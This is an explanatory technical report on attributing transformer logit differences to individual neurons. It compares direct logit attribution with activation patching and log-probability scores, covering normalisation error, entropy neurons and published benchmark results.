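# Attributing logit differences to individual neurons in transformers, compared with activation patching

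## Neurons, logits and logit differences in a transformer

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the parts of a trained neural network turn its input into its output. In a language model, the smallest parts that researchers usually examine are neurons. One common way to study a neuron is to measure how much it contributes to the model's choice between two possible next words. After "The parents", for example, a model of English should score "are" higher than "is", and researchers can try to divide the gap between the two scores among neurons. Direct logit attribution does this from a single run of the model, by splitting the gap into a sum of terms. Activation patching changes a neuron's value, runs the rest of the model again and measures how much the gap changes. The two methods can disagree about the same neuron. Understanding why requires some knowledge of the transformer,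 the architecture behind nearly all current language models, and of the routes by which a neuron's output reaches the final scores.

### From tokens to logits

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding table then maps each token to a vector. Llama-7B, the smallest model in *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), uses vectors of 4,096 numbers and passes them through 32 layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a feedforward block (also called an MLP), which processes each position separately.

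Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, describe the architecture that Llama shares with later open models such as Qwen and Mistral. Each block takes a rescaled copy of the vector at a position, computes an output of the same length from it, and adds that output to the original vector. The vector at any depth is therefore the token's embedding plus the outputs of all the blocks so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

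Each block only adds to the stream, so whatever one block adds stays there until another block adds its opposite. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 blocks, Sun and colleagues found that the fourth block adds extreme values to a few coordinates at a few tokens. These values dominate the stream there through most of the network, until the 62nd block adds values of similar size and opposite sign. A large term in the sum may therefore be mostly cancelled by another term.

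After the last layer the model multiplies the stream at each position by the unembedding matrix. This matrix has one vector for every token in the vocabulary, and the dot product of that vector with the stream is the token's logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. To predict the next token only the stream at the last position matters. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, point out, multiplication by a matrix distributes over a sum, so each logit is itself a sum with one term for every component that added something to the last position's stream:

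logit of token A = u(A) · (embedding + all attention outputs + all feedforward outputs),

where u(A) is the unembedding vector of A.

Normalisation prevents this from being exact. Just before unembedding, Llama models divide the stream by its root mean square (a measure of its overall size), which depends on every term. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) fixes the divisor at its value in the original run, which makes the logits linear in the components' outputs again. The resulting split is exact for that run, but changing a component also changes the divisor, so the fixed-divisor figure becomes an approximation.

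### Feedforward neurons

A feedforward block is a large collection of small units working side by side. In the plain form each unit has a vector of input weights w and an output vector v. Given the normalised stream x, it computes a single number, its activation

a = f(w · x),

and adds a × v to the stream. Here f is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The input weights determine how strongly the unit responds. The output vector is fixed by training and never changes from prompt to prompt, so everything that varies between two prompts is in the one number a. A unit of this kind is a feedforward neuron, and the block's output is the sum of a × v over all of them.

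Current models mostly use a gated version, which Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested against the plain one. (It gave better predictions in his experiments, and he offered no explanation beyond "divine benevolence".) A gated neuron has two input vectors, a gate vector g and a linear input vector w, and its activation is a product:

a = Swish(g · x) × (w · x), with Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)).

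The output side is the same as before. If g · x is 4 and w · x is 2, the activation is about 7.9. If g · x is −4 instead, the gate is nearly shut and the activation is about −0.14. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) emphasizes that when the gate is open, the activation takes the sign of w · x, which is easy to miss for anyone used to ReLU. The same neuron can therefore add its output vector v on one prompt and subtract it on another, so a list of the tokens that v promotes does not show whether the neuron raised or lowered their logits in a given case. The paper also reports that, across 12 models, the median cosine similarity between the linear input vector and the output vector was positive in early layers and negative in the last ones, which suggests that many late neurons remove from the stream some of what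 they respond to.

Ferrando and colleagues justify counting these hidden units by considering a network that multiplies its input by two matrices in a row. Rotating the intermediate numbers and undoing the rotation in the second matrix would leave the output unchanged, so no single intermediate number has a special status. If a nonlinear function is applied to each number separately, the second matrix can no longer undo the rotation. This makes the individual activations more likely to mean something on their own, but doesn't guarantee that they do.

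### Attention neurons

To update a position, an attention head computes positive weights that sum to one over that position and all earlier ones. It also computes a value vector from the stream at each of those positions. The head then takes the weighted average of the value vectors and multiplies it by its output matrix. In Llama-7B, each value vector has 128 coordinates, and the output matrix maps their average back to 4,096.

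Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, carry the idea of a neuron over to this computation. Take the k-th coordinate of a head's value vector. Its input weights are the k-th row of the head's value matrix, call it r, and its output vector is the k-th column of the output matrix, call it o. If the stream at some position p is x(p), and the head gives that position the weight α(p), then the vector this attention neuron carries from p to the position being updated is

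α(p) × (r · x(p)) × o.

The form matches a feedforward neuron, a number times a fixed vector, but the number is computed differently. Part of it is the attention weight, which the head computes separately using its query and key matrices and applies equally to all 128 coordinates. The other part, r · x(p), involves no nonlinear function of its own.

That second point weakens the case for treating attention neurons as natural units, because the rotation argument applies fully to them. If we rotate a head's value coordinates and undo the rotation in its output matrix, the model behaves exactly as before but has a different set of attention neurons. Ferrando and colleagues use "neuron" only for values that come out of an elementwise nonlinearity and call everything else a unit or a dimension. The wider definition works well for bookkeeping, since it splits each head's output completely and puts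 both kinds of block on the same scale.

### One neuron, many positions

A transformer applies the same weights at every token position, so a neuron's vectors are the same at each one. Its activation varies because the residual stream varies from position to position. A neuron might be strongly active at "parents" and inactive at "The". *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the same neuron at different positions as distinct nodes. In this report, a node always means one neuron at one position.

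The distinction matters in practice because the important activity is often at a token other than the last. *ADAG* (2026) reports how much every feedforward neuron contributed to the logit of the correct next token in 100 web documents, each cut to 128 tokens. In layer 0, the first layer, the neuron that contributed most was at an earlier position than the prediction more than half the time. A neuron's activation can also depend on more distant tokens. For a random sample of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers.

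The number of nodes is large even for a small model. Yu and Ananiadou give the sizes of the two models they studied, from which the totals per token position follow:

| | Llama-7B | GPT-2 large |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward neurons | 32 layers × 11,008 = 352,256 | 36 layers × 5,120 = 184,320 |
| Attention neurons | 32 layers × 32 heads × 128 = 131,072 | 36 layers × 20 heads × 64 = 46,080 |
| Total per position | 483,328 | 230,400 |

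A ten-token prompt in Llama-7B therefore has 4,833,280 nodes. Only some of them add to the last position's stream. Attention neurons add to it from every position, because heads move information between positions, while a feedforward neuron adds only to the stream at its own position. Leaving out the feedforward nodes at the nine earlier positions and counting the embedding, the final vector is a sum of 1,662,977 terms, which agrees with the general formula Yu and Ananiadou derive.

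### The logit difference

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 1 to every logit changes no probability, so a single logit has no natural zero, and a neuron that raises all logits equally doesn't change the prediction. Subtracting one logit from another cancels such uniform shifts, along with anything else the two candidates share. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with a prompt in which John and Mary go to a store and that ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", where the correct continuation is "Mary". Some components raise the logits of names in general, "John" as much as "Mary". The difference between those two logits excludes the effect of such components and keeps the effect of those that distinguish the two names.

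In symbols, the logit difference between tokens A and B is

logit(A) − logit(B) = (u(A) − u(B)) · x,

with x the normalised final stream. The whole comparison comes down to one fixed direction, u(A) − u(B), which *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) terms the logit difference direction. The quantity also equals the difference in log-probability, because the softmax total is the same for both tokens and cancels. A logit difference of 3 means that the model gives A about 20 times the probability of B, and a difference of 0 means even odds.

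Heimersheim and Nanda prefer this measure to probabilities partly because it fits the network's additive structure. If a component always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1, it contributes +1 in favour of "Mary" in the prompt above, regardless of the other components. Its effect on the probability of "Mary" would depend on how likely "Mary" already was. They estimate that adding 2 to a logit can shift a probability by one percentage point or by forty.

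The logit difference has drawbacks as a metric. It can grow because the right answer's logit rose or because the wrong answer's fell, and the difference alone does not show which. If a model strongly favours the wrong answer, almost any disruption that pushes its predictions towards uniform will also raise the difference, so damage can look like improvement. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the individual logits or log-probabilities as well.

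### Clean and counterfactual prompts

A logit difference measures how strongly the model favours one answer over another on one prompt. To find out which nodes are responsible, researchers usually need a second prompt for comparison. The clean prompt shows the behaviour, and the counterfactual prompt (often called "corrupted") differs from it in some controlled way. Arora and colleagues use pairs from a test of subject-verb agreement, such as "The parents", which takes "are", and "The parent", which takes "is". A harder pair adds a second noun between the subject and its verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like" and "The athletes that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete" or "athletes" rather than "managers". The two prompts normally have the same number of tokens, so that every node in one has a counterpart in the other.

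The choice of counterfactual prompt determines which nodes the comparison can find. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest three comparisons for prompts about the Colosseum. Pairing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, so differences point to nodes involved in identifying the landmark and recalling where it is. Pairing it with an Italian version changes the language. Comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" isolates the choice of which fact to recall. The comparison will miss a node that is equally active on both prompts, even if the model could not answer without it.

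### Direct, indirect and total effects

Changing one node's value, for instance from its clean value to its counterfactual one, can affect the logits in more than one way. McGrath and colleagues distinguish these ways using definitions from the study of causation.

- The **total effect** is the change in the output when the node takes its new value and the model recomputes everything that depends on it.
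- The **direct effect** is the change in the output when the node takes its new value and every other node keeps the value it had before.
- The **indirect effect** is the change in the output when the node itself keeps its old value, but the nodes downstream take the values that the change would have given them.

If the output is a sum of the nodes' contributions, as it is once the final normalisation is fixed, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. These two effects can have opposite signs.

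McGrath and colleagues, working with the outputs of whole layers, observe that only components at the last position can directly affect the next token, because anything at an earlier position has to pass through an attention head to reach the last one. For single neurons, this holds only for the feedforward kind. An attention neuron at an earlier position can also have a direct effect, because it is already part of a head and its value can enter the last position's stream without passing through any later layer.

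### A toy model

A model with three neurons, small enough to work through by hand, shows that these quantities can differ. It has one token position and no normalisation. Neuron N1 is in an early layer, and its activation depends only on the prompt. It is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual. N2 and N3 are in a later layer and take N1 as their only input. N2 stays at zero until N1 exceeds 1, while N3 copies N1 whenever N1 is positive.

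| | Rule | Clean prompt | Counterfactual prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | set by the prompt | 2 | 0 |
| N2 | ReLU(N1 − 1) | 1 | 0 |
| N3 | ReLU(N1) | 2 | 0 |
| Logit difference | 1 × N1 + 3 × N2 − 1 × N3 | 3 | 0 |

The multipliers 1, 3 and −1 stand for the dot product of each neuron's output vector with the logit difference direction. N3's multiplier is negative, so its activity shifts the logit difference towards the wrong token. N1 affects the output by three routes: directly through the residual stream, through N2, and through N3.

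## Splitting a logit difference into direct neuron contributions

Direct logit attribution takes the vector that a node adds to the last position's residual stream and projects it onto the direction that separates the two tokens' logits. The result is the node's score, in logits. The scores of all the nodes, plus terms for the embedding and biases, add up to the logit difference. The method covers only direct effects. If a neuron affects the logits by changing a later neuron's input, that effect counts towards the later neuron's score.

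### Deriving the score of a neuron

Let h be the stream at the last position after the final layer, before normalisation. A Llama model divides h by its root mean square, call it s, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. If γ is the list of these weights and ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate, the logit difference is

logit(A) − logit(B) = (u(A) − u(B)) · (γ ⊙ h) / s.

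The weights γ are the same on every prompt, so they can move to the other side of the dot product. Researchers call this folding. It gives a single direction,

d = γ ⊙ (u(A) − u(B)),

and the logit difference becomes (d · h) / s.

GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates from each of them before dividing, and adds a learned bias at the end. As Elhage and colleagues pointed out, subtracting the average is a fixed linear operation, so it can also be folded into d by subtracting d's own average from each of its coordinates. The bias adds a constant to the logit difference that depends on the two tokens but not on the prompt.

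That leaves the division by s, which direct logit attribution handles by fixing s at its value in the run under study. The result of the computation stays the same, as *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) notes. Since h is a sum of vectors, the logit difference is now a sum of numbers, one for each vector. A feedforward neuron at the last position added a × v to the stream, so its contribution is

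a × (v · d) / s.

An attention neuron adds a separate vector for each source position p, and its contribution from that position is

α(p) × (r · x(p)) × (o · d) / s,

where x(p) is the normalised stream that the head receives at p. In words, this is the attention weight times the value coordinate times the projection of the output vector.

If a gated feedforward neuron has an activation of 7.9, with v · d = 0.2 and s = 2, it raises the logit difference by 0.79. On a prompt where its linear input has the opposite sign, the activation is −7.9 and the neuron lowers the difference by 0.79. On the prompt "The parents", an attention head might put weight 0.6 on "parents" and 0.4 on "The". If a neuron in that head has a value coordinate of 1.5 at "parents" and −0.5 at "The", with o · d = 0.4 and s = 2, it contributes 0.18 from "parents" and −0.04 from "The".

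Adding everything up gives

logit(A) − logit(B) = embedding term + feedforward neurons at the last position + attention neurons from all positions + bias terms.

The split leaves no remainder, because each step only regrouped the terms of one sum. Llama models have no biases in these blocks, so the embedding is the only term outside the neurons. GPT-2 has biases in both kinds of block, and each bias adds a term.

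Within one run, s is the same for every node, so leaving it out multiplies all the scores by the same factor and doesn't affect their order. Published formulas often omit it, and the equations of Yu and Ananiadou and those in *ACE* (2025) go straight from the final stream to the unembedding matrix. *ACE* also proves that a feedforward neuron's term adds to a logit independently of the other neurons. The proof takes every activation as given, but removing a neuron can also change activations in later layers, so the logit may not change by the amount of that neuron's term.

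Leaving out γ is a more serious mistake, because γ scales some coordinates more than others and can change how the neurons rank. The mistake has become easier to make. TransformerLens, a library for inspecting transformers, used to fold γ into the unembedding matrix by default when it loaded a model. According to *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026), version 3.0.0 (April 2026) replaced the old loader with one that keeps the original weights unless the user turns on a compatibility mode.

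### Zero scores, and the cost of the calculation

A feedforward neuron at any position before the last scores exactly zero, because its output can reach the last position only through a later attention head, and the method divides that head's output among the head's own attention neurons. In a ten-token prompt, 3,170,304 of Llama-7B's 4,833,280 nodes, about two thirds, score zero this way. These nodes can still be important. In "The athlete that the managers like", a feedforward neuron that detects a singular noun at "athlete" could be essential for choosing the right verb and would still score zero.

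Attention weights raise a similar problem. The formula treats α(p) as fixed, so it attributes none of the logit difference to neurons for causing the head to attend to position p.

*Direct logit attribution* (Wendler, 2024) separates direct from indirect effects by writing the logits as U(a + R(a)), where a is the output of an attention head, U is the unembedding matrix, and R(a) stands for everything that comes after the attention block. The direct effect is Ua. Direct logit attribution calculates this term for each component without working out how R depends on a.

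The attribution therefore needs only one forward pass and no gradients. The pass produces the activations, the attention weights, the value vectors and s. The projections v · d and o · d depend only on the model's weights and the two tokens, so they can be reused for every prompt with the same two candidate answers. For Llama-7B, computing them for all 483,328 neurons takes about two billion multiplications, less than a third of what it takes to process one token. After that, each node takes only a few multiplications.

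Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, applied the split by source position to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on prompts with two conflicting instructions, such as a developer asking for at least ten sentences and a user asking for fewer than five. Zeng added up the attention contributions from each instruction's tokens to the next token's logit. In about 26% of conflicts between developer and user, the two totals had opposite signs, so one instruction raised the logit while the other lowered it. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) also splits logits by layer, head and source position. Both papers report results for whole heads or groups of tokens, but a head's contribution from one position is the sum of its attention neurons' contributions from that position.

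The method doesn't need a counterfactual prompt either, so a high score doesn't always mean that a neuron contributes to the change in the model's answer. A neuron that favours "are" over "is" equally strongly after "The parents" and "The parent" can score highly on both without contributing to that change. Subtracting each neuron's score on the counterfactual prompt from its score on the clean one removes the part common to both.

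### The toy model

The three-neuron model has no normalisation, so s is 1 and each score is the activation times the multiplier.

| | Activation on the clean prompt | Multiplier | Direct contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | 2 | 1 | +2 |
| N2 | 1 | 3 | +3 |
| N3 | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| Sum | | | 3 |

All three neurons have zero activation on the counterfactual prompt, so subtracting their scores on that prompt would change nothing. N2 ranks first. N1's score of 2 counts only what it adds directly to the residual stream, not its effect on N2 and N3, whose activations would both be zero without it.

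A logit difference is the logarithm of the odds between two tokens, a fact that *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) uses to compare models whose internals are hidden. Each neuron's contribution therefore multiplies the odds. N1 multiplies them by about 7.4, N2 by about 20 and N3 by about 0.14, giving combined odds of about 20 to 1. *IG-Lens* (2026) notes that direct logit attribution is additive for logits but not for probabilities, and proposes a calculation that divides a probability exactly among layers. Yu and Ananiadou instead rank neurons by how much each one increases the log probability of the answer.

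### From the logit lens to single neurons

Direct logit attribution grew out of the logit lens, a technique from 2020 that applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as if the model ended there, to show which tokens have the highest logits. Those logits combine all contributions up to that layer, and direct logit attribution splits the total into the separate contributions.

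*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens failed to produce plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT Neo, and that intermediate layers may represent features differently from the final one. Direct logit attribution scores still add up in such models, but an early neuron's score may reveal little about its function if later layers convert its output into another form before it affects the answer.

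Elhage and colleagues presented their approach as a step beyond the logit lens. They argued that it is more natural to connect the output of each head and neuron to the logits than to treat the residual stream, which is the sum of these outputs, as the basic object of study. They worked mainly with models that had at most two layers and no feedforward blocks. One example is an induction head, which looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. They showed how much such a head added to the logit of each next token in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*. This contribution is the attention formula above, summed over source positions and value coordinates. They had less to report on feedforward neurons, and had limited success in finding ones they could interpret. They noted that neurons in the last layer affect the logits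 linearly, while earlier neurons are harder to analyze because their output also passes through later feedforward layers.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) applied the approach to GPT-2 small, a trained language model, on the task with John and Mary in the store. Across 100,000 sentences, the correct name's logit exceeded the other name's by 3.56 on average and was higher in 99.3% of cases. To find which attention heads directly affected this difference, they replaced each head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along routes that passed through no other attention head. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 raised the difference strongly, and two in layers 10 and 11 lowered it.

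They then used projection to check what these heads were doing, taking the dot product of a head's output with each name's unembedding vector and comparing it with how much the head attended to that name. The correlation was above 0.81 over 500 examples, which supported the idea that the three helpful heads copy whichever name they attend to. According to a footnote, these dot products are not scaled properly because GPT-2 small normalises the stream before unembedding, but attempts to correct for this were complicated and gave similar results. Unlike the neuron-level method, the study looked only at heads. Its replacement experiments also let a head's influence pass through later feedforward layers, so their "direct" effects cover more than a projection does.

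*Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) divides a layer's contribution to a logit difference among learned directions in the residual stream instead of among neurons. For a prompt ending "The appropriate next action is to", it found that the final layer of Qwen3.5-2B contributed +0.7 to the logit gap between two candidate tokens, with the normalisation scale held fixed.

### How many neurons share a prediction

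*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) compares a conventional transformer with models of the same size whose internal units have values between 0 and 1. Penalties during training push these units towards acting like on/off detectors. Given "The cat is much bigger", the models predict "than". Direct logit attribution spread this prediction over about 1,200 effective contributors in the conventional model, about 31 in one of the detector models, and about 15 in a version with an extra penalty on units that are active together.

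The count of 1,200 is small compared with the 36,864 feedforward neurons that a model shaped like the conventional one, with 12 layers and a stream of 768 numbers, normally has at each position. It is still far too many to read as a list. The count also includes attention components, and it comes from only one prediction in a model with 125 million parameters. Other predictions may be more or less concentrated. Even in the detector models, continuations such as "be" after "They will never" were spread over hundreds of components. Oskin also split only the logit of "than", not a difference between two logits. A difference might involve fewer neurons, since the contributions of those that raise both logits equally would cancel.

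Any count of this kind depends on the counting rule, because contributions can cancel. In the toy model, N2's score equals the whole logit difference, so by one rule a single neuron accounts for the answer. But N1 and N3 each have a score two thirds as large as N2's in absolute size, and they seem unnecessary only because they cancel. The absolute sizes of the three contributions add up to 7, more than twice the logit difference. In a real model, the scores of a few top-ranked neurons can easily add up to more than the full logit difference, with many smaller negative scores offsetting the excess.

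### What fixing the scale costs

Removing a neuron also changes s, so the neuron's score only approximates how far the logit difference would fall without it, even if all other neurons kept their activations.

The size of the error follows from the formulas above. Let L be the logit difference (leaving out any constant from the final bias), c the component's score and k the old scale divided by the scale after removal. Then

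fall in the logit difference = k × c − (k − 1) × L.

If removal leaves the scale unchanged, k is 1 and the fall is exactly c. Otherwise the error depends on L, the whole logit difference, and can be large compared with a small score. Suppose L is 3 and an attention head has a score of 0.3. If the stream's scale is 5% larger with the head than without it, k is 1.05 and the fall is 0.165, just over half the score. A single neuron usually changes the scale much less. With the same L, a neuron with a score of 0.05 and a k of 1.0005 gives a fall of 0.0485.

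In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the error for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They compared each head's score for the correct next token's logit with the change in that logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final residual stream and recomputed the normalisation. They did the same for two fine-tuned versions of the model, one without LayerNorm. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the average measured effect.

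| Version of GPT-2 Small | Average error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.07% | 29.92% to 66.10% |
| Fine-tuned, LayerNorm kept | 57.85% | 38.52% to 74.52% |
| Fine-tuned, LayerNorm removed | 0.00% | 0.00% to 0.00% |

An error of about half the effect is serious for anyone who wants to know how much a given head matters. But the result doesn't transfer directly to neurons and logit differences. Heads add much larger vectors than single neurons do. The experiment also used one logit, so L in the formula is that whole logit, including any part it shares with every other token's logit. In a logit difference, that shared part cancels from both L and c.

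The error is largest, relative to the true effect, for components that mostly stretch or shrink the stream. If a component adds a vector pointing the same way as the rest of the stream, normalisation cancels its effect completely, yet the component still gets a score. *READ* (2026) raises this problem for a video model that is a state-space model rather than a transformer. In that model, 32–44% of the readout direction lay along the stream and so had no effect on the logit. *READ* addresses the problem by averaging the gradient over the change that each block makes to the stream. This matters for whole blocks, since the median block in that model shifted the stream by 23.8% of its length.

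In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence for single neurons. They set neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small to their average activations and measured the change in the model's prediction loss, once with the LayerNorm scale free to change and once with it fixed. No later layer comes between these neurons and the output, so any gap between the two measurements is due to the scale. The gap was not significant for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it was large for six others, which they call entropy neurons. For some of these six, the effect with the scale fixed was only a small fraction of the full effect.

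Entropy neurons have large output vectors that hardly affect any logit directly. In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen of the stream's 768 dimensions have almost no effect on the logits through the unembedding matrix, and entropy neurons add their output almost entirely there. This makes the stream larger, so the normalisation divides by a larger number and all the logits move closer together. The model becomes less confident, but its top token rarely changes. In the formula, c is close to zero and the effect is −(k − 1) × L. With L equal to 3 and k equal to 1.02, removing the neuron would raise the logit difference by 0.06, but its direct logit attribution score would be about zero. Stolfo and colleagues found such neurons in several families of models, including LLaMA2 7B.

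Removing LayerNorm solves the problem but requires extra training. Baroni and colleagues replaced the changing scale with a constant, one normalisation step at a time, and fine-tuned the model after each replacement. On a filtered set of web and other text, GPT-2 Small's loss rose from 2.79 to 2.88, and the loss of GPT-2 XL, the largest version, rose from 2.37 to 2.40. On the unfiltered set, a handful of sequences with extreme losses raised GPT-2 XL's average above 130. The models without LayerNorm were also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the three most important entropy neurons no longer affected the loss, which fits the explanation that they work through the scale. Baroni and colleagues advise caution in using the altered models as stand-ins for the originals, since their internals are similar but not the same.

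## Scoring neurons by change in probability and finding the neurons upstream

A logit difference compares the right answer with one chosen alternative. Yu and Ananiadou instead score each neuron by how much it raises the answer's log probability, which compares the answer with the whole vocabulary. The high-scoring neurons act directly on the final residual stream, as in direct logit attribution. Yu and Ananiadou then use a second score to find the earlier neurons that activated them.

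### Why the other tokens matter

Yu and Ananiadou explain their score with an imaginary vocabulary of four tokens. Before a neuron adds anything, the stream gives these tokens logits of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The table shows how different neurons would change the probabilities.

| The neuron adds | Resulting logits | Resulting probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.03, 0.09, 0.24, 0.64 |
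| 1, 1, 1, 3 | 2, 3, 4, 7 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.93 |
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 4, 3, 4, 5 | 0.20, 0.07, 0.20, 0.53 |
| 6, 4, 4, 4 | 7, 6, 7, 8 | 0.20, 0.07, 0.20, 0.53 |
| 6, 2, 2, 2 | 7, 4, 5, 6 | 0.64, 0.03, 0.09, 0.24 |
| −6, −2, −2, −2 | −5, 0, 1, 2 | 0.00, 0.09, 0.24, 0.66 |

Adding 6, 4, 4, 4 to the logits raises the first token's logit twice as much as adding 3, 1, 1, 1, but gives the same probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits. The last two rows use the same output vector with activations of opposite sign, which a gated neuron can produce, and the first token goes from most likely to almost impossible.

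The effect also depends on what is already in the residual stream. A neuron that adds 3, 1, 1, 1 to the logits of four tokens raises the first by 2 relative to the others, and one that adds 1, 1, 1, 3 does the same for the fourth. The first token starts at a probability of 3%, and its log probability rises by 1.81. The fourth starts at 64% and has less room to grow, so its log probability rises by only 0.37. Both neurons would score 2 if measured by their contribution to the logit difference between the favoured token and any of the others.

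### The log-probability increase

Let h be the last position's stream just before a block adds its output, and let c be the vector that one neuron in the block contributes. The neuron's score for an answer token w is

score = log p(w | h + c) − log p(w | h),

where p(w | h) is the probability that w would get if the model multiplied h by the unembedding matrix straight away and applied softmax. For a feedforward neuron, h already includes the output of the attention block in the same layer.

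Some algebra shows how this relates to a logit difference. Write b(t) for the amount that c adds to the logit of token t. Then

score = b(w) − log Σ p(t | h) × exp(b(t)),

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. A single neuron usually changes each logit only slightly, and in that case

score ≈ Σ p(t | h) × (b(w) − b(t)).

Each term in brackets is the neuron's contribution to the logit difference between w and one other token. The score is roughly the average of these contributions, weighted by each token's current probability. A neuron gets a high score for suppressing a probable alternative to w, but almost no score for suppressing an implausible one. Projection onto a logit difference instead puts all the weight on one alternative, which the researcher chooses.

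Including every token in the score takes more computation. Llama-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so projecting the output vectors of all its neurons onto the vocabulary takes about 63 trillion multiplications, compared with two billion for a single logit difference direction.

The weights p(t | h) come from applying the logit lens partway through the network, so the score shares that technique's weakness in models whose middle layers represent tokens differently from the last one. The same vector can also score differently in different layers. Yu and Ananiadou measured this by moving from the embedding to the final stream in 60 equal steps and recording the answer's probability at each step. In Llama-7B, the log probability rose almost steadily for the first 40 steps and then more slowly, while the probability itself rose mostly in the last 20. Ranking neurons by increase in probability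 therefore favours those in layers 23 to 31, counting from zero, whereas ranking by increase in log probability finds them from layer 17 on.

The scores of whole blocks add up exactly to the total rise in log probability, since each block starts where the previous one stopped. The scores of single neurons add up only roughly, because the formula adds each neuron separately to the block's input. On questions about languages, the scores of Llama-7B's feedforward neurons summed to 2.5, against 1.74 for the same blocks scored whole. The positive scores alone summed to 77.4, so negative scores must have cancelled about 75 of that total.

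### Comparing eight scores

To test the score, Yu and Ananiadou took questions from the quiz dataset TriviaQA whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. They kept those where the right token was among the model's top ten predictions and ranked above other words in the same category, which left 1,350 sentences for GPT-2 large and 3,141 for Llama-7B. For each sentence, they ranked the feedforward neurons with each of eight scores, set the weights of the top ten neurons to zero and ran the model again. The table gives the average probability of the right token afterwards.

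| Neurons ranked by | GPT-2 large | Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No neurons zeroed | 7.1% | 21.5% |
| Increase in log probability | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| Increase in probability | 3.7% | 10.0% |
| Log probability from the neuron's vector alone | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| Activation size divided by the answer's rank in the output vector | 4.0% | 13.0% |
| Answer's rank in the output vector | 5.8% | 18.1% |
| Length of the output vector | 7.1% | 21.3% |
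| Activation size × length of the output vector | 8.1% | 22.6% |
| Activation size | 8.6% | 22.9% |

According to Yu and Ananiadou, the log probability from the neuron's vector alone is the score closest to direct logit attribution. It equals the log-probability increase that the neuron would produce in an empty stream, minus a constant, so it weighs all competing tokens equally. When neurons were chosen by a score that also accounts for the stream, removing them lowered the right token's final probability by a further 1.6 percentage points in Llama-7B and 0.2 in GPT-2 large. This gain is small compared with the gap between any score that considers the answer token and those that ignore it. Removing the most active neurons even raised the right token's probability slightly, perhaps because many of them favour competing tokens.

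Activation size's poor results may depend on the task. *NEAT* (Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra, 2025) tested nearly the same scores on GPT-2 large, using the last word of ten sentences from a hate-speech dataset. Zeroing the ten most active neurons cut the right token's average probability to 0.7%, while zeroing the top ten by log-probability increase left it at 10%. Average log probability gave the opposite order, falling to −5.2 for the most active neurons and −10.9 for those with the largest log-probability increases. Both results could occur if zeroing the second group made the right token very unlikely in nine sentences but barely changed its probability in the tenth. Ten sentences are too few to settle which score is better, but they do show that zeroing the most active neurons is not always harmless.

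The original experiment tested only two models, both from before 2025. Zeroing a neuron's weights removes its contribution at every token position, but the score measures only its contribution at the last one. The experiment also zeroes only the ten neurons that a score selected, so it can't reveal important neurons that the score missed or show that the rest of the ranking is in the right order. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) compares eight scores of its own by a stricter standard. Removing a group of neurons must change the prediction substantially, and keeping that group while removing most other neurons in the tested layers must roughly preserve the prediction.

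### How the score compares with measured effects

A fuller check would be to change every neuron in turn, rank the neurons by the measured effects, and compare that ranking with the one based on log-probability increase. No published study appears to have done this. Yu and Ananiadou left comparison with causal and gradient-based methods to future work. Two later papers, *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (2024) and *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), considered intervening on every neuron but rejected it because it required too much computation.

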